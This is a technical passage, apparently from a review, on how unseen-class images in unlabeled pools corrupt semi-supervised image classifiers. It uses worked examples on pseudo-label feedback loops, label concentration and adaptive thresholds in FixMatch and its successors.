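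Suppose the pool contains a jet, a glider and a biplane, all from the unseen class "airplane", and each receives 0.9 of any update the model makes on one of the others. The jet starts exactly at the threshold, with $p = 0.95$ and $m = 2.944$. The glider starts at $p = 0.94$ and $m = 2.752$, and the biplane at $p = 0.93$ and $m = 2.587$. The table gives the probability of "bird" after each step.

| Step | Jet | Glider | Biplane |
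|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.940 | 0.930 |
| 1 | 0.955 | 0.945 | 0.936 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.940 |
| 3 | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.952 |

For the first three steps, the model trains only on the jet. The glider crosses the threshold at the third step, although it has not yet been in the loss, and the model trains on it from then on. The jet's gap grew by less at each of these steps (0.100, 0.091, 0.083) because updates shrink as the prediction becomes more confident. At the fourth step the gap grows by 0.162, since the glider's update now adds to the jet's own. The biplane also crosses the threshold at that step, whereas with the jet's updates alone it would still have been below it, at 0.948.

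A single false label affects training less as the model fits it, but a group of similar images with the same false label can keep the feedback loop going. The example leaves out everything that might counteract the loop, such as labeled images, and its steps are much larger than those in real training.

### Where labeled examples push back

Now suppose a classifier for deer and horses has pseudo-labeled a horse "deer" with a probability of 0.95. Training on the pseudo-label widens the gap between the horse's deer and horse scores by 0.10. But the labeled set contains horses, and one of them may have similar features. If the model gives that labeled horse a probability of 0.8 for "horse", training on it shifts its own gap by $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ toward "horse". At the same 0.9 share, the mislabeled horse's gap shifts by 0.36 in that direction. Its gap therefore shrinks by 0.26 overall, its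 confidence in "deer" falls to 0.936, and it drops out of the loss.

The airplane has no such protection, because labeled animals can only push it toward another false class.

Even for the horse, the protection is limited. Once the model gives the labeled horse a probability above about 0.944, the push from its label is weaker than the push from the false pseudo-label. A network can fit a few dozen labeled images almost perfectly, after which they have little influence on anything else. This may partly explain why confirmation bias is so much worse with few labels.

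Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, looked for this contrast in a trained network by comparing the gradient from each kind of unlabeled sample with an ideal supervised direction. Seen-class samples with a wrong label often produced gradients that pointed against that direction. Gradients from unseen-class samples were mostly at right angles to it. They conclude that mislabeled seen-class samples do more damage per sample, while unseen-class samples act more like random noise.

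Because the gradients are at right angles, training on the labeled images also does little to undo what the model learns from unseen-class samples, which fits the airplane's case. Whether those samples act as "random noise" depends on their labels. Updates in random directions mostly cancel out, but if most airplanes are labeled "bird", their updates add up. The measurement is also weak evidence about unseen classes, because gradients in a large network are often close to perpendicular anyway. Chen, Fu and colleagues found almost no alignment between the labeled and unlabeled gradients in the last layer of FixMatch, whether or not the pool contained unseen classes.

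### Wrong labels that arrive late

If the loop works as described, false labels on unseen-class samples should build up as training pushes more of these samples over the threshold. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, recorded when each pseudo-label first appeared. Their classes form a known tree, with the seen classes as its leaves. A pseudo-label may be as general as "gull" or as specific as one species, and the model assigns it when the total probability of the classes it covers exceeds 0.95. The correct label for an unseen gull species is therefore "gull", and the label becomes wrong only if the model later assigns one of the seen species.

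On iNaturalist19, a collection of wildlife photographs, with ten labeled images per class, the model assigned the correct pseudo-labels early in training. The wrong ones came later, in a separate wave, mostly on unseen-class images that looked like the class they were assigned. Over the whole run, the model gave unseen-class images more and more specific labels, and a growing share of those labels were wrong.

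Rising confidence late in training could produce this pattern even without feedback, since networks tend to become more confident the longer they train. But in a run with 20 labels per class, Wallin and colleagues found that performance declined as training went on and that blocking the late labels prevented the decline, so those labels were hurting performance. They trained only small classifiers on top of a frozen network that computed the image features, so the problem can arise even when the features never change.

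### Pseudo-labels that pile up on one class

The jet, the glider and the biplane all received the label "bird". In a real pool, the labels given to unseen-class images could be spread over all the seen classes, which would make their effect on any one class smaller. Han and colleagues examined how these labels are distributed.

They first trained a model on the labeled images only and looked at the first set of pseudo-labels it produced. As a measure of concentration they divided the number of pseudo-labels in the most common class by the number in the least common one. They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even distribution,

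$$\sum_{i} q_i \log \frac{q_i}{u_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of pseudo-labels in class $i$ and $u_i$ the share that class would have if all were equal. The divergence is zero for a perfectly even distribution.

| Dataset (seen/unseen classes) | Ratio, seen-class images | Ratio, unseen-class images | Divergence, seen-class images | Divergence, unseen-class images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6/4) | 1.5 | 18.3 | 0.013 | 0.364 |
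| CIFAR-10 (5/5) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| SVHN (6/4) | 1.1 | 4.5 | 0.001 | 0.103 |
| CIFAR-100 (50/50) | 5.2 | 213.8 | 0.077 | 0.418 |
| Tiny ImageNet (100/100) | 3.7 | 187.2 | 0.073 | 0.409 |

Pseudo-labels for seen-class images are spread fairly evenly across the seen classes because these classes are equally frequent in the pool and the model mostly recognizes them. Images from an unseen class have no correct label available and share certain features, so most of them get the label of the seen class that best fits those features.

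The large ratios for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet partly reflect the number of classes, since one rare class among 50 or 100 is enough to produce them. But when Han and colleagues drew 50 random splits into seen and unseen classes for each of several datasets, the pseudo-labels on unseen classes were more concentrated every time. The same was true when the seen classes came from CIFAR-10 and the unseen ones were house-number digits.

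Self-training then made the concentration worse. After training on a pool that contained only vehicles, the model put almost all the test vehicles into a single animal class, along with many test images of the other five animals. In a separate measurement, the fraction of unseen-class data given a seen-class pseudo-label kept growing during training, as expected from the loop.

A little arithmetic suggests how a class can absorb images that have nothing to do with airplanes. The last layer of a classifier usually has one bias term per class, a number that it adds to that class's score for every image. In a training step, the bias of a class rises by an amount proportional to

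$$\sum_i \big(y_{i,k} - p_{i,k}\big)$$

where $y_{i,k}$ is 1 if image $i$ has label $k$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1,200 pseudo-labeled images pass the threshold in a six-class model, each with a confidence of 0.97 and the remaining 0.03 spread evenly over the other five classes. If every class has 200 of them, the images of a class push its bias up by 6, the other 1,000 push it down by 6, and nothing changes. If one class has 700 and the others 100 each, the bias of the large class gets a net push of +18 and each of the others −3.6. Every image, including a labeled or unlabeled dog, then scores a little higher for the large class. These figures are invented, but they show why the distribution of the false labels matters as well as their number.

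### What the explanation leaves open

Han and colleagues suggest that the concentration grows because labeled data do not counteract it. They call this only a "possible reason", and no experiment in the paper isolates it. They say that as the concentration grows, the largest class dominates the loss and the classifier deteriorates.

One detail of their setup does support it. Half the images in every training step were labeled (128 of 256), far more than the 16 in 100 that worked for Arazo and colleagues, yet the model still assigned the vehicles to one class. Having many correct labels for animals apparently does not stop the model from fitting a false label for vehicles.

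The link between concentration and lost accuracy is weaker. On the all-vehicle pool, pseudo-labeling finished 2.24 points below the labeled-only baseline, a gap several times the variation between runs, so the pool did lower accuracy. But several results suggest that concentration is at most part of the cause.

- Evenly spread false labels can do more harm than concentrated ones. Remapping the unseen classes of CIFAR-100 gave every seen class the same number of false labels, yet it cost far more accuracy than the model's own, concentrated labels did.
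- Evening out the labels did not restore the baseline. Rebalanced pseudo-labeling, which cuts every class down to the size of the smallest, recovered 1.41 of the 2.24 points, and some of that gain must come from the unseen-class images it removes along the way.
- Giving rare pseudo-labels more weight, which changes the balance without removing any images, helped by about half a point when unseen classes made up 25% or 50% of the pool. It made no difference at 75%, and training diverged at 100%.
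- More concentration did not mean more harm across datasets. On all-unseen pools, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet had higher divergences than CIFAR-10 but smaller losses. (They also have many more classes, so the divergences are only roughly comparable.)

Han and colleagues report no accuracy for the split of CIFAR-10 into five seen and five unseen classes. That split would have been a useful test because its pseudo-labels were barely concentrated. If concentration causes the damage, self-training should do little harm there.

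Their curves of accuracy against the unseen-class share don't isolate the effect of unseen classes either. Accuracy fell steadily from 78.23% with no unseen classes in the unlabeled pool to 73.97% with only unseen classes. But the pool always held 20,000 images, so each added vehicle, from an unseen class, replaced an animal from a seen one. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* criticizes this design because the decline may come from the lost animals. Comparing the model trained with 100% unseen classes to the labeled-only baseline avoids that problem, since neither had any unlabeled animals.

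This feedback loop does not always dominate training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained on 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and an unlabeled pool with equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Their improved form of self-training reached 92.62% accuracy, compared with 85.83% for training on the labeled images alone. Filtering out suspected unseen-class images beforehand added only half a percentage point. However, half the pool came from seen classes, and the labeled-only model was already fairly accurate.

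False labels can become more concentrated on some seen classes with hardly any loss of accuracy, as they did when Chen, Fu and colleagues added house-number digits to a CIFAR-10 pool. To measure the effect of this concentration, a study would have to keep the unseen-class images and the number of false labels fixed and vary only how unevenly those labels fall on the seen classes. Han and colleagues' comparisons also change the unseen-class images, the number of false labels, or which class each image is assigned to.

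## What consistency regularization adds to the loop

In the loop described so far, the model trains on each image with the label it already gives that image. FixMatch takes the label from a weakly altered copy and trains on a strongly altered one, so it also applies false labels to versions of the image that the model had not yet misclassified.

### Larger corrections on altered copies

Sohn and colleagues contrast FixMatch with classic pseudo-labeling, which in their formulation computes the loss on the same prediction that produced the label:

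$$\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big[\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big]\; H(\hat{q}_b,\, q_b)$$

An image enters this sum only if its top probability is at least $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.95$, the loss on that image is at most $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05, so the image changes the model very little.

Suppose FixMatch accepts an airplane because the model gives the weak copy a probability of 0.95 for "bird". The strong copy has harsh colors and a blank square over one wing, and the model gives it only 0.30 for "bird", so the loss is 1.20. The size of the gradient on the bird score is one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.70 for the strong copy, 14 times the 0.05 for the weak copy.

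FixMatch also draws a new strong alteration each time an image comes up. Its default training run has $2^{20}$ steps with 448 unlabeled images each, so each image in a pool of 50,000 comes up about 9,400 times. If an airplane passes the threshold as "bird" half the time, the model trains on about 4,700 distorted copies of it with that label.

Consistency regularization improves accuracy on seen classes by making the network learn more of each class's features. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) analyzes a simplified setting where some images show several features of their class and others show only one. Strong alteration randomly removes features, so the network has to learn to predict the label from whichever ones remain. FixMatch and ordinary supervised training both classify the images with several features perfectly. On the images with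 only one, supervised training gets about 50% right and FixMatch nearly 100%.

The same mechanism probably teaches the model to mislabel airplanes based on more of their features. Suppose the model labels an airplane "bird" because of its wings. When the blank square hides the wings, the training target is still "bird", so the model has to associate that label with the fuselage or the tail. It may then confidently assign "bird" to a previously ignored photograph that shows only a tail.

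### How far a label can travel

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, describe this spread as movement through a graph. Their method, UDA, is a close predecessor of FixMatch. Every possible image is a node, and an edge connects two images if an alteration can turn one into the other. They assume that alterations are reversible and never change the true class, so no path connects images of different classes.

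If a component contains one labeled image, consistency training can spread that image's label to every other image in the component. Altering only the labeled images spreads the label just one step. In the researchers' illustration with 15 images, plain supervised learning determines the labels of 4, strong alteration of the labeled images determines 9, and consistency training with the same alterations determines all 15.

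They also calculate how often this fails for lack of a labeled image. If a labeled image falls into component $i$ with probability $P_i$, and there are $m$ labeled images, the chance that the method cannot infer the label of a new test image is

$$\sum_i P_i\,(1-P_i)^m$$

With ten equally likely components, the chance is about 12% for 20 labeled images and 1.5% for 40.

A component of airplanes has $P_i = 0$ because the labeled set never contains an airplane. It adds nothing to the sum and stays unlabeled in the idealized graph. A softmax classifier, however, must divide its probability among the known classes. Once it makes confident predictions on a few airplanes, those predictions take the place of the missing labeled image, and consistency training can spread them through the component.

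### Why consistency corrects errors on seen classes

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed theory of when this spreading corrects wrong pseudo-labels. A first classifier $G_{\mathrm{pl}}$ labels the unlabeled data, and the theory addresses how accurate a new classifier $G$ can be if it fits those labels while giving similar inputs the same prediction.

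Let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ be the set of points within a small distance of some altered version of $x$. Two inputs are neighbors if their sets overlap, and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the set of all neighbors of points in a set $V$. The theory has three main conditions.

The first classifier's error rate on its worst class, $\bar{a}$, must be less than $1/3$.

Each class must also satisfy expansion, which means that any small part of it has a much larger neighborhood. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of inputs in class $i$. For every set $V$ with $P_i(V) \le \bar{a}$,

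$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{\bar{c}\,P_i(V),\, 1\}, \qquad \bar{c} > 3$$

Finally, the classes must be separated, meaning that only a small fraction $\mu$ of inputs $x$ may have a point in $\mathcal{B}(x)$ whose true class differs from that of $x$.

The new classifier minimizes a weighted sum of two error rates. One, $L(G, G_{\mathrm{pl}})$, is how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels. The other, $R(G)$, is how often its prediction changes somewhere in $\mathcal{B}(x)$. With $c = \min\{1/\bar{a}, \bar{c}\}$, the sum is, up to a constant,

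$$\frac{c+1}{c-1}\,L(G, G_{\mathrm{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,R(G)$$

Wei and colleagues prove that the best classifier $\hat{G}$ by this measure satisfies

$$\mathrm{Err}(\hat{G}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(G_{\mathrm{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mathrm{Err}$ is the error rate against the true classes. If $c = 6$, the pseudo-labels are 10% wrong and $\mu$ is 0.1%, the new classifier's error is at most about 4.2%. At $c = 3$ the first factor equals 1 and the guarantee of improvement disappears.

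The proof works by counting the pseudo-labels that the new classifier contradicts. Suppose the first classifier called 900 of 1,000 horses "horse" and 100 "deer", and let $c = 6$. If the new classifier keeps "deer" for those 100 and is fully consistent, it must also call all their neighbors "deer". The neighborhood contains at least 600 horses, of which at most 100 have the pseudo-label "deer", so the classifier contradicts at least 500 "horse" pseudo-labels. Calling all 1,000 "horse" contradicts only 100 pseudo-labels. Fitting the pseudo-labels therefore favors "horse", because the wrong labels are in the minority and most horses in their neighborhood are labeled correctly.

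The theorem describes the best possible classifier, which training may not find. *How Does Unlabeled Data Improve Generalization in Self-Training?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the theorem covers a single round of pseudo-labeling and does not discuss how to reach the optimum. Expansion also refers to all images that could occur, because the images in an actual training set are too far apart to be neighbors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) notes that the bound requires pseudo-labels on most of the data, whereas FixMatch ignores every image whose confidence is below its threshold.

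### The same argument with an unseen class

In *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, a survey of the theory, Mey and Loog (2022) warn that unlabeled data can reduce performance when a method's assumptions about the data's distribution fail. Wei and colleagues assume that every input belongs to exactly one of the $K$ classes. The table compares a seen class (horse) with an unseen one (airplane) under Wei and colleagues' conditions.

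| Condition | Horse | Airplane |
|---|---|---|
| The true class is among the $K$ outputs | yes | no |
| Expansion: small parts have large neighborhoods | plausible | just as plausible |
| Separation from the other classes | mostly | likely, since airplanes look unlike animals |
| The first classifier is wrong on less than a third | if it is good enough | wrong on all of them |

Consistency still affects the airplanes, because the counting argument doesn't require the majority label to be true. Suppose the first classifier called 900 of 1,000 airplanes "bird" and 100 "deer". With $c = 6$, keeping the 100 "deer" labels again conflicts with at least 500 others, so the consistent labeling that changes the fewest labels calls all 1,000 "bird". Smoothing therefore gives the whole region the same false label.

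This conclusion is an inference, as Wei and colleagues prove nothing about unseen classes, but their theorem seems to cover them. It uses the true class only as a fixed assignment of inputs to outputs, so one can assign the airplanes to "bird". If the airplanes expand, lie apart from the other five animals, and got the label "bird" more than two-thirds of the time, the conditions hold for this assignment. This requires a looser version of the theorem, which Wei and colleagues also mention, in which only the sets of mislabeled inputs have to expand. The bound then limits how many airplanes get a label other than "bird".

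The inference also has limits. An unseen class may consist of several disconnected groups, such as jets in the sky and propeller planes on grass, and each could get a different label. If the first labels are split more evenly, with "bird" on one side of the region and "deer" on the other, the classifier can keep both labels and make inconsistent predictions only along the border. The argument also doesn't explain why Han and colleagues saw almost all vehicles end up in a single animal class, because ships and trucks should be separate regions and those runs used ordinary pseudo-labeling.

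Whether the separation condition holds depends on how similar the unseen class is to a seen one. Chen, Fu and colleagues distinguish near unseen classes, whose content is closer to the labeled task, from far ones, which are clearly unrelated to it. If the labeled set contains dogs, wolves would be a near unseen class. Altered pictures of wolves overlap with altered pictures of dogs, so the label "dog" can spread from dogs to wolves. A false label on wolves, such as "deer", could also spread to dogs. A label on airplanes is less likely to spread to animals this way.

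Some theory includes unlabeled data that belong to none of the classes, but under gentler conditions. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) studies two classes with normally distributed inputs, where only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabeled data is relevant and the rest is pure noise centered on zero. Self-training still works for any fixed $\alpha$, but the number of relevant examples it needs grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$. If half the pool is irrelevant, self-training needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many unlabeled examples in total. The noise lies evenly on both sides of any boundary through zero, so its false labels split equally between the two classes, whereas real unseen classes form clusters whose false labels mostly go to a few seen classes.

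Sun, Shi and Li (2023), in *A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning*, allow structured unseen classes. They prove an error bound for grouping seen and unseen classes together and analyze when labels help. Their method learns groups from a graph and doesn't have to assign an airplane to an animal class, so the bound doesn't describe FixMatch.

### Thresholds that follow the model

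A fixed confidence threshold of 0.95 leaves much of the unlabeled data unused. In *SoftMatch*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested FixMatch on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons with four labeled points, and the threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. Several successors to FixMatch therefore accept less confident pseudo-labels, especially for classes the model learns more slowly.

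FlexMatch, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, sets a separate threshold for each class.

1. For each class $c$, count the unlabeled images that the model assigns to $c$ with a confidence above $\tau = 0.95$. Call the count $\sigma(c)$.
2. Divide it by the largest count of any class, $\beta(c) = \sigma(c) / \max_{c'} \sigma(c')$. Early in training the divisor is instead the number of images that have not yet passed $\tau$, if that is larger, because a new model may assign most images to one class.
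3. Set the threshold for class $c$ to $\frac{\beta(c)}{2-\beta(c)}\,\tau$.

A low count of confident predictions for a class is supposed to mean that the model has learned that class poorly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that this holds when the unlabeled classes are about equally frequent. Unseen classes break that condition even if the seen ones are balanced. For example, using invented counts, a pool might contain 2,500 images of each of six animals and 5,000 images of airplanes, 3,600 of which the model confidently labels "bird".

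| | Animals only | With 5,000 airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident "bird" labels | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Confident "deer" labels (same for dog, frog, horse) | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Confident "cat" labels | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Threshold for "bird" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Threshold for "deer" | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Threshold for "cat" | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The thresholds for deer and cats fall sharply because the airplanes inflated the count for "bird", even though the model has learned deer and cats exactly as well as before. With six classes, the top probability is always at least about 0.17, so every image whose top class is "cat" now enters training. That includes any of the other 1,400 airplanes that look slightly more like cats than any other class.

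FlexMatch's published results do not show such a collapse. On STL-10, whose unlabeled pool contains some images from outside the labeled classes, it had a lower error than FixMatch, for example 8.23% against 9.81% with 250 labels. It had a higher error than FixMatch on SVHN, 6.72% against 1.96% with 1,000 labels, perhaps because the digits in house numbers are not equally common.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, drop the fixed 0.95 altogether. Their overall threshold starts at $1/K$, which practically every image passes, and then follows a running average of the model's confidence on unlabeled images. The idea is to use many labels early, when the model is unsure, and to become stricter as it improves. FreeMatch also keeps a running average $\tilde{p}(c)$ of the probability given to each class, and the threshold for class $c$ is

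$$\tau_t(c) = \frac{\tilde{p}_t(c)}{\max_{c'} \tilde{p}_t(c')}\,\tau_t$$

Airplanes affect both factors. If the model's average confidence is 0.94 on animals and 0.60 on airplanes, and each makes up half of the pool, the overall threshold settles near 0.77. The uncertain airplanes lower the threshold enough that an airplane labeled "bird" with a probability of 0.80 enters training, although FixMatch would have excluded it. If airplanes also raise the average probability of "bird" to 0.30 while "cat" is at 0.10, the threshold for "cat" drops to about 0.26.

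SoftMatch replaces the cutoff with a weight. With $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ as running estimates of the mean and variance of the confidence, an image with top probability $\max(p)$ gets the weight

$$\lambda(p) = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(\max(p)-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right) & \text{if } \max(p) < \mu_t \\[2mm] \lambda_{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When confidence has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.10, an image at 0.85 gets 88% of the full weight and one at 0.70 gets 14%. FixMatch would use neither. Chen, Tao and colleagues calculate that the average weight never falls below half the maximum, which they count as an advantage. But if three-quarters of the unlabeled images belong to unseen classes, the seen-class images can supply at most a quarter of the maximum total weight. At least half of the weight assigned would then go to unseen-class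 images, whose pseudo-labels are all false.

Before computing the weight, SoftMatch divides each class's probability by that class's average over the unlabeled data and rescales the results to sum to one. With the averages from the FreeMatch example (0.30 for "bird", 0.10 for "cat" and 0.15 for the others), an image with 0.60 for "cat", 0.20 for "bird" and 0.05 for each of the rest is weighted as if its confidence were 0.75. If the image instead has 0.60 for "bird" and 0.20 for "cat", it is weighted as if its confidence were 0.375. This step works against the pile-up because an airplane labeled "bird" loses weight, but real birds lose weight too, and an airplane labeled "cat" gains some.

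*Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses the expansion condition to argue for accepting doubtful labels on rare classes. The argument is that if the model confidently assigns a few samples to a class, the region around them probably contains more of that class. This is reasonable as long as those samples really belong to the class, but if they are airplanes labeled "cat", the region around them contains more airplanes.

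The practical effect of the lower confidence threshold is less clear than the formulas suggest. In *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, FreeMatch lost more accuracy than FixMatch on CIFAR-10 as unseen-class images were added, but much less on CIFAR-100.

### Soft and averaged targets

Consistency training does not need one-hot labels. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, train a "student" network to match the full probabilities of a "teacher", whose weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta$:

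$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

The loss is the squared distance between the student's and teacher's probability vectors, each computed with its own random noise. If the teacher gives an airplane 0.40 for "bird", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for each of the other four animals, the loss pulls the student's "bird" probability toward 0.40, whereas a one-hot label would pull it toward 1. The squared distance between two probability vectors is never more than 2, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. With $\alpha = 0.999$, the value used for most of the training, each step moves the teacher only a thousandth of the way toward the student, so one batch of airplanes hardly changes the targets.

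Mean Teacher has no confidence threshold, so every unseen-class image is used in training. Tarvainen and Valpola warn of confirmation bias. If the generated targets are weighted too heavily, the consistency loss outweighs the classification loss on labeled images, and the model stops learning anything new. They therefore increase the weight of the consistency loss gradually.

Interpolation consistency training (ICT) combines this teacher with mixup. Verma, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolation Consistency Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, blend two unlabeled images and train the student to predict the same blend of the teacher's two predictions:

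$$f_\theta\big(\lambda u_j + (1-\lambda)u_k\big) \approx \lambda f_{\theta'}(u_j) + (1-\lambda) f_{\theta'}(u_k)$$

ICT's target can never be more confident than the weighted average of the teacher's confidences on the two images. If the teacher labels an airplane "bird" with probability 0.50 and a dog "dog" with probability 0.90, the target for an equal blend of the two has a top probability of at most 0.70. ICT therefore does not turn a moderately confident guess into a certain label, as pseudo-labeling does.

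Despite that caution, ICT worked well when all classes were shared. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, it reduced the error of a 13-layer network from 21.75% to 7.29%. Verma and colleagues show mathematically that ICT smooths the classifier most effectively where the classifier's predictions are confident, and on the half-moon data it worked less well after they lowered the confidence. An airplane that the teacher classifies with low confidence should therefore have less influence than one it classifies confidently.

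In the re-evaluation on CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, adding unseen-class images changed ICT's accuracy by less than half a point. But ICT barely beat the labeled-only baseline without them, so its accuracy may have been stable mainly because it was learning little from the unlabeled data.

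## How much harm unseen classes do, and what causes it

Much of the research on unseen classes goes back to a 2018 experiment by Oliver and colleagues. On a task with six animal classes and 400 labels per class, they tested pseudo-labeling, Mean Teacher, a simpler consistency method called the Π-Model, and virtual adversarial training (VAT), which searches for the tiny change to an image that alters the prediction most. All the methods became less accurate as vehicle classes replaced animal classes in the unlabeled pool, and in some cases they did worse than training on the labeled images alone. Oliver and colleagues concluded that it may be better to pay for more labels than to collect unlabeled data that has little to do with the task.

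The baseline was strong because the researchers gave it the same 1,000 tuning trials as every other method. However, they tuned every method on the ordinary ten-class version of CIFAR-10 and kept those settings for the mismatched pools. They point out that retuning might have narrowed the gap. For example, a smaller weight on the unlabeled loss would have limited the influence of the vehicles.

Their pool also had a fixed number of classes, so each added vehicle class replaced an animal class. Later tests often share this problem. *OpenCoS* (2021) always uses a pool of 50,000 images, so at an unseen-class share of 80% only 10,000 seen-class images remain. ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch, lost accuracy rapidly in that test. The loss may be due to the 40,000 unseen-class images or to having 40,000 fewer seen-class images.

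Some tests of this kind found little harm. *MixMOOD* (Calderon-Ramirez, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2020) tested MixMatch in 90 mismatch scenarios, each with 3,000 unlabeled images. MixMatch usually still beat the labeled-only baseline when half the unlabeled images came from unseen classes. With 60 labels for five of the CIFAR-10 classes, the baseline reached 38.0% accuracy, while MixMatch reached 45.3% with no unseen classes in the pool and 44.3% with a pool that contained only the other five classes.

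### Adding unseen classes without removing seen ones

In *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, He, Dong and colleagues kept the seen-class images in the unlabeled pool fixed and changed only the number of unseen-class images. In their main test, the first five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, car, bird, cat, deer) were seen, with 100 labels in total, and the other five (dog, frog, horse, ship, truck) were unseen.

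Their variable $r$ is the fraction of the 25,000 available unseen-class images that they added, not the unseen-class share of the pool. The pool probably also held 5,000 seen-class images, because another of their experiments used that number and got nearly the same results as this one did at $r = 0.2$. If so, the unseen-class share is about 50% at $r = 0.2$ and about 83% at $r = 1$. The table gives accuracy on the seen classes in percent, averaged over three runs.

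| Method | No unseen-class images | 5,000 added | 25,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled-only baseline | 61.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| MixMatch | 73.1 | 70.8 | 67.6 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 54.7 | 36.5 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 72.3 | 44.0 |
| UASD | 61.8 | 61.9 | 61.8 |

Of the 15 methods tested, 13 were less accurate with all 25,000 unseen-class images than with none. But only six finished below a baseline trained only on labeled data, one of them by a single point. So the measured harm depends on the comparison. The unseen-class images lowered pseudo-labeling's accuracy by 2.3 points, but it was still 3.7 points above the baseline. They lowered FreeMatch's accuracy by 32 points, leaving it almost 18 points below the baseline.

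UASD, which trains on averages of the network's past predictions, stayed level with the baseline throughout. It did no harm, but it gained nothing from the unlabeled images even when all of them belonged to seen classes. A flat accuracy curve can mean that a method learns nothing from its unlabeled data.

These results also weaken the idea that a good starting model protects against unseen classes. FreeMatch started 14 points above the baseline and collapsed, while ordinary pseudo-labeling started only 6 points above it and barely changed. In *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), the accuracy of the baseline method with 250 CIFAR-10 labels similarly fell from 88.16% to 70.3% as the number of scene photographs from the LSUN dataset increased.

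He, Dong and colleagues write in their abstract that unseen classes do not necessarily impair semi-supervised models and may even improve them under certain conditions. The first claim is correct, but the abstract understates the harm shown in their table. On a tabular dataset about forest cover, every method stayed within two points of its clean accuracy, and on ImageNet-100, FixMatch lost only about three points. On the CIFAR datasets, however, unseen classes usually reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, below the baseline of 42.2%.

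The evidence that unseen classes can improve accuracy is weaker, because much of it comes from FixMatch. Adding 5,000 truck images raised FixMatch's accuracy from 61.2% to 71.0%, while adding 5,000 frog images lowered it to 50.4%. Adding MNIST handwritten digits raised it to about 70%, although digits can hardly teach a network to tell cats from deer. FixMatch was slightly worse than the labeled-only baseline before unseen classes were added, so something was probably already wrong with its training, and the added images may have helped by accident. The tables of standard deviations leave out FixMatch, so readers can't tell how much its accuracy varied from run to run.

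Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also held the seen-class images fixed in *USE* and found the same pattern. With 1,000 CIFAR-100 labels, FixMatch reached 79.4% on a clean pool, just under the labeled-only 80.1%, and 84.9% when 20% of the pool came from Tiny ImageNet. Because the clean run didn't beat the labeled-only baseline, this improvement isn't good evidence that unseen classes help. In *Exploration and Exploitation of Unlabeled Data for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023), FixMatch did almost as well on mixed pools from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as on the same pools without the unseen classes.

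He, Dong and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with 5,000 unseen-class images in every pool and a varying number of seen-class ones. FixMatch reached 60.3% with 25,000 seen-class images, 54.8% with 5,000 and 41.9% with none. Losing seen-class data therefore lowers accuracy, and the older curves mix this effect with that of adding unseen-class images. Those curves are still useful in practice, because when half of 50,000 images scraped from the web are irrelevant, the irrelevant images do take the place of useful ones.

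### An index of concentration

In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues asked whether other problems can arise while accuracy on the seen classes stays stable. They added images from six other sources to a fixed CIFAR-10 pool with 40 labels, with the added images making up at most half the total. They ran FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch and DS3L five times per setting. DS3L weights unlabeled images by their similarity to the labeled classes.

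Their main diagnostic is a class concentration index. It averages the predicted probabilities over the $N$ unlabeled images in a batch and measures how far the average is from an even distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$\bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(c \mid u_i), \qquad \mathrm{CCI} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar{p}_c \log \frac{\bar{p}_c}{1/K}$$

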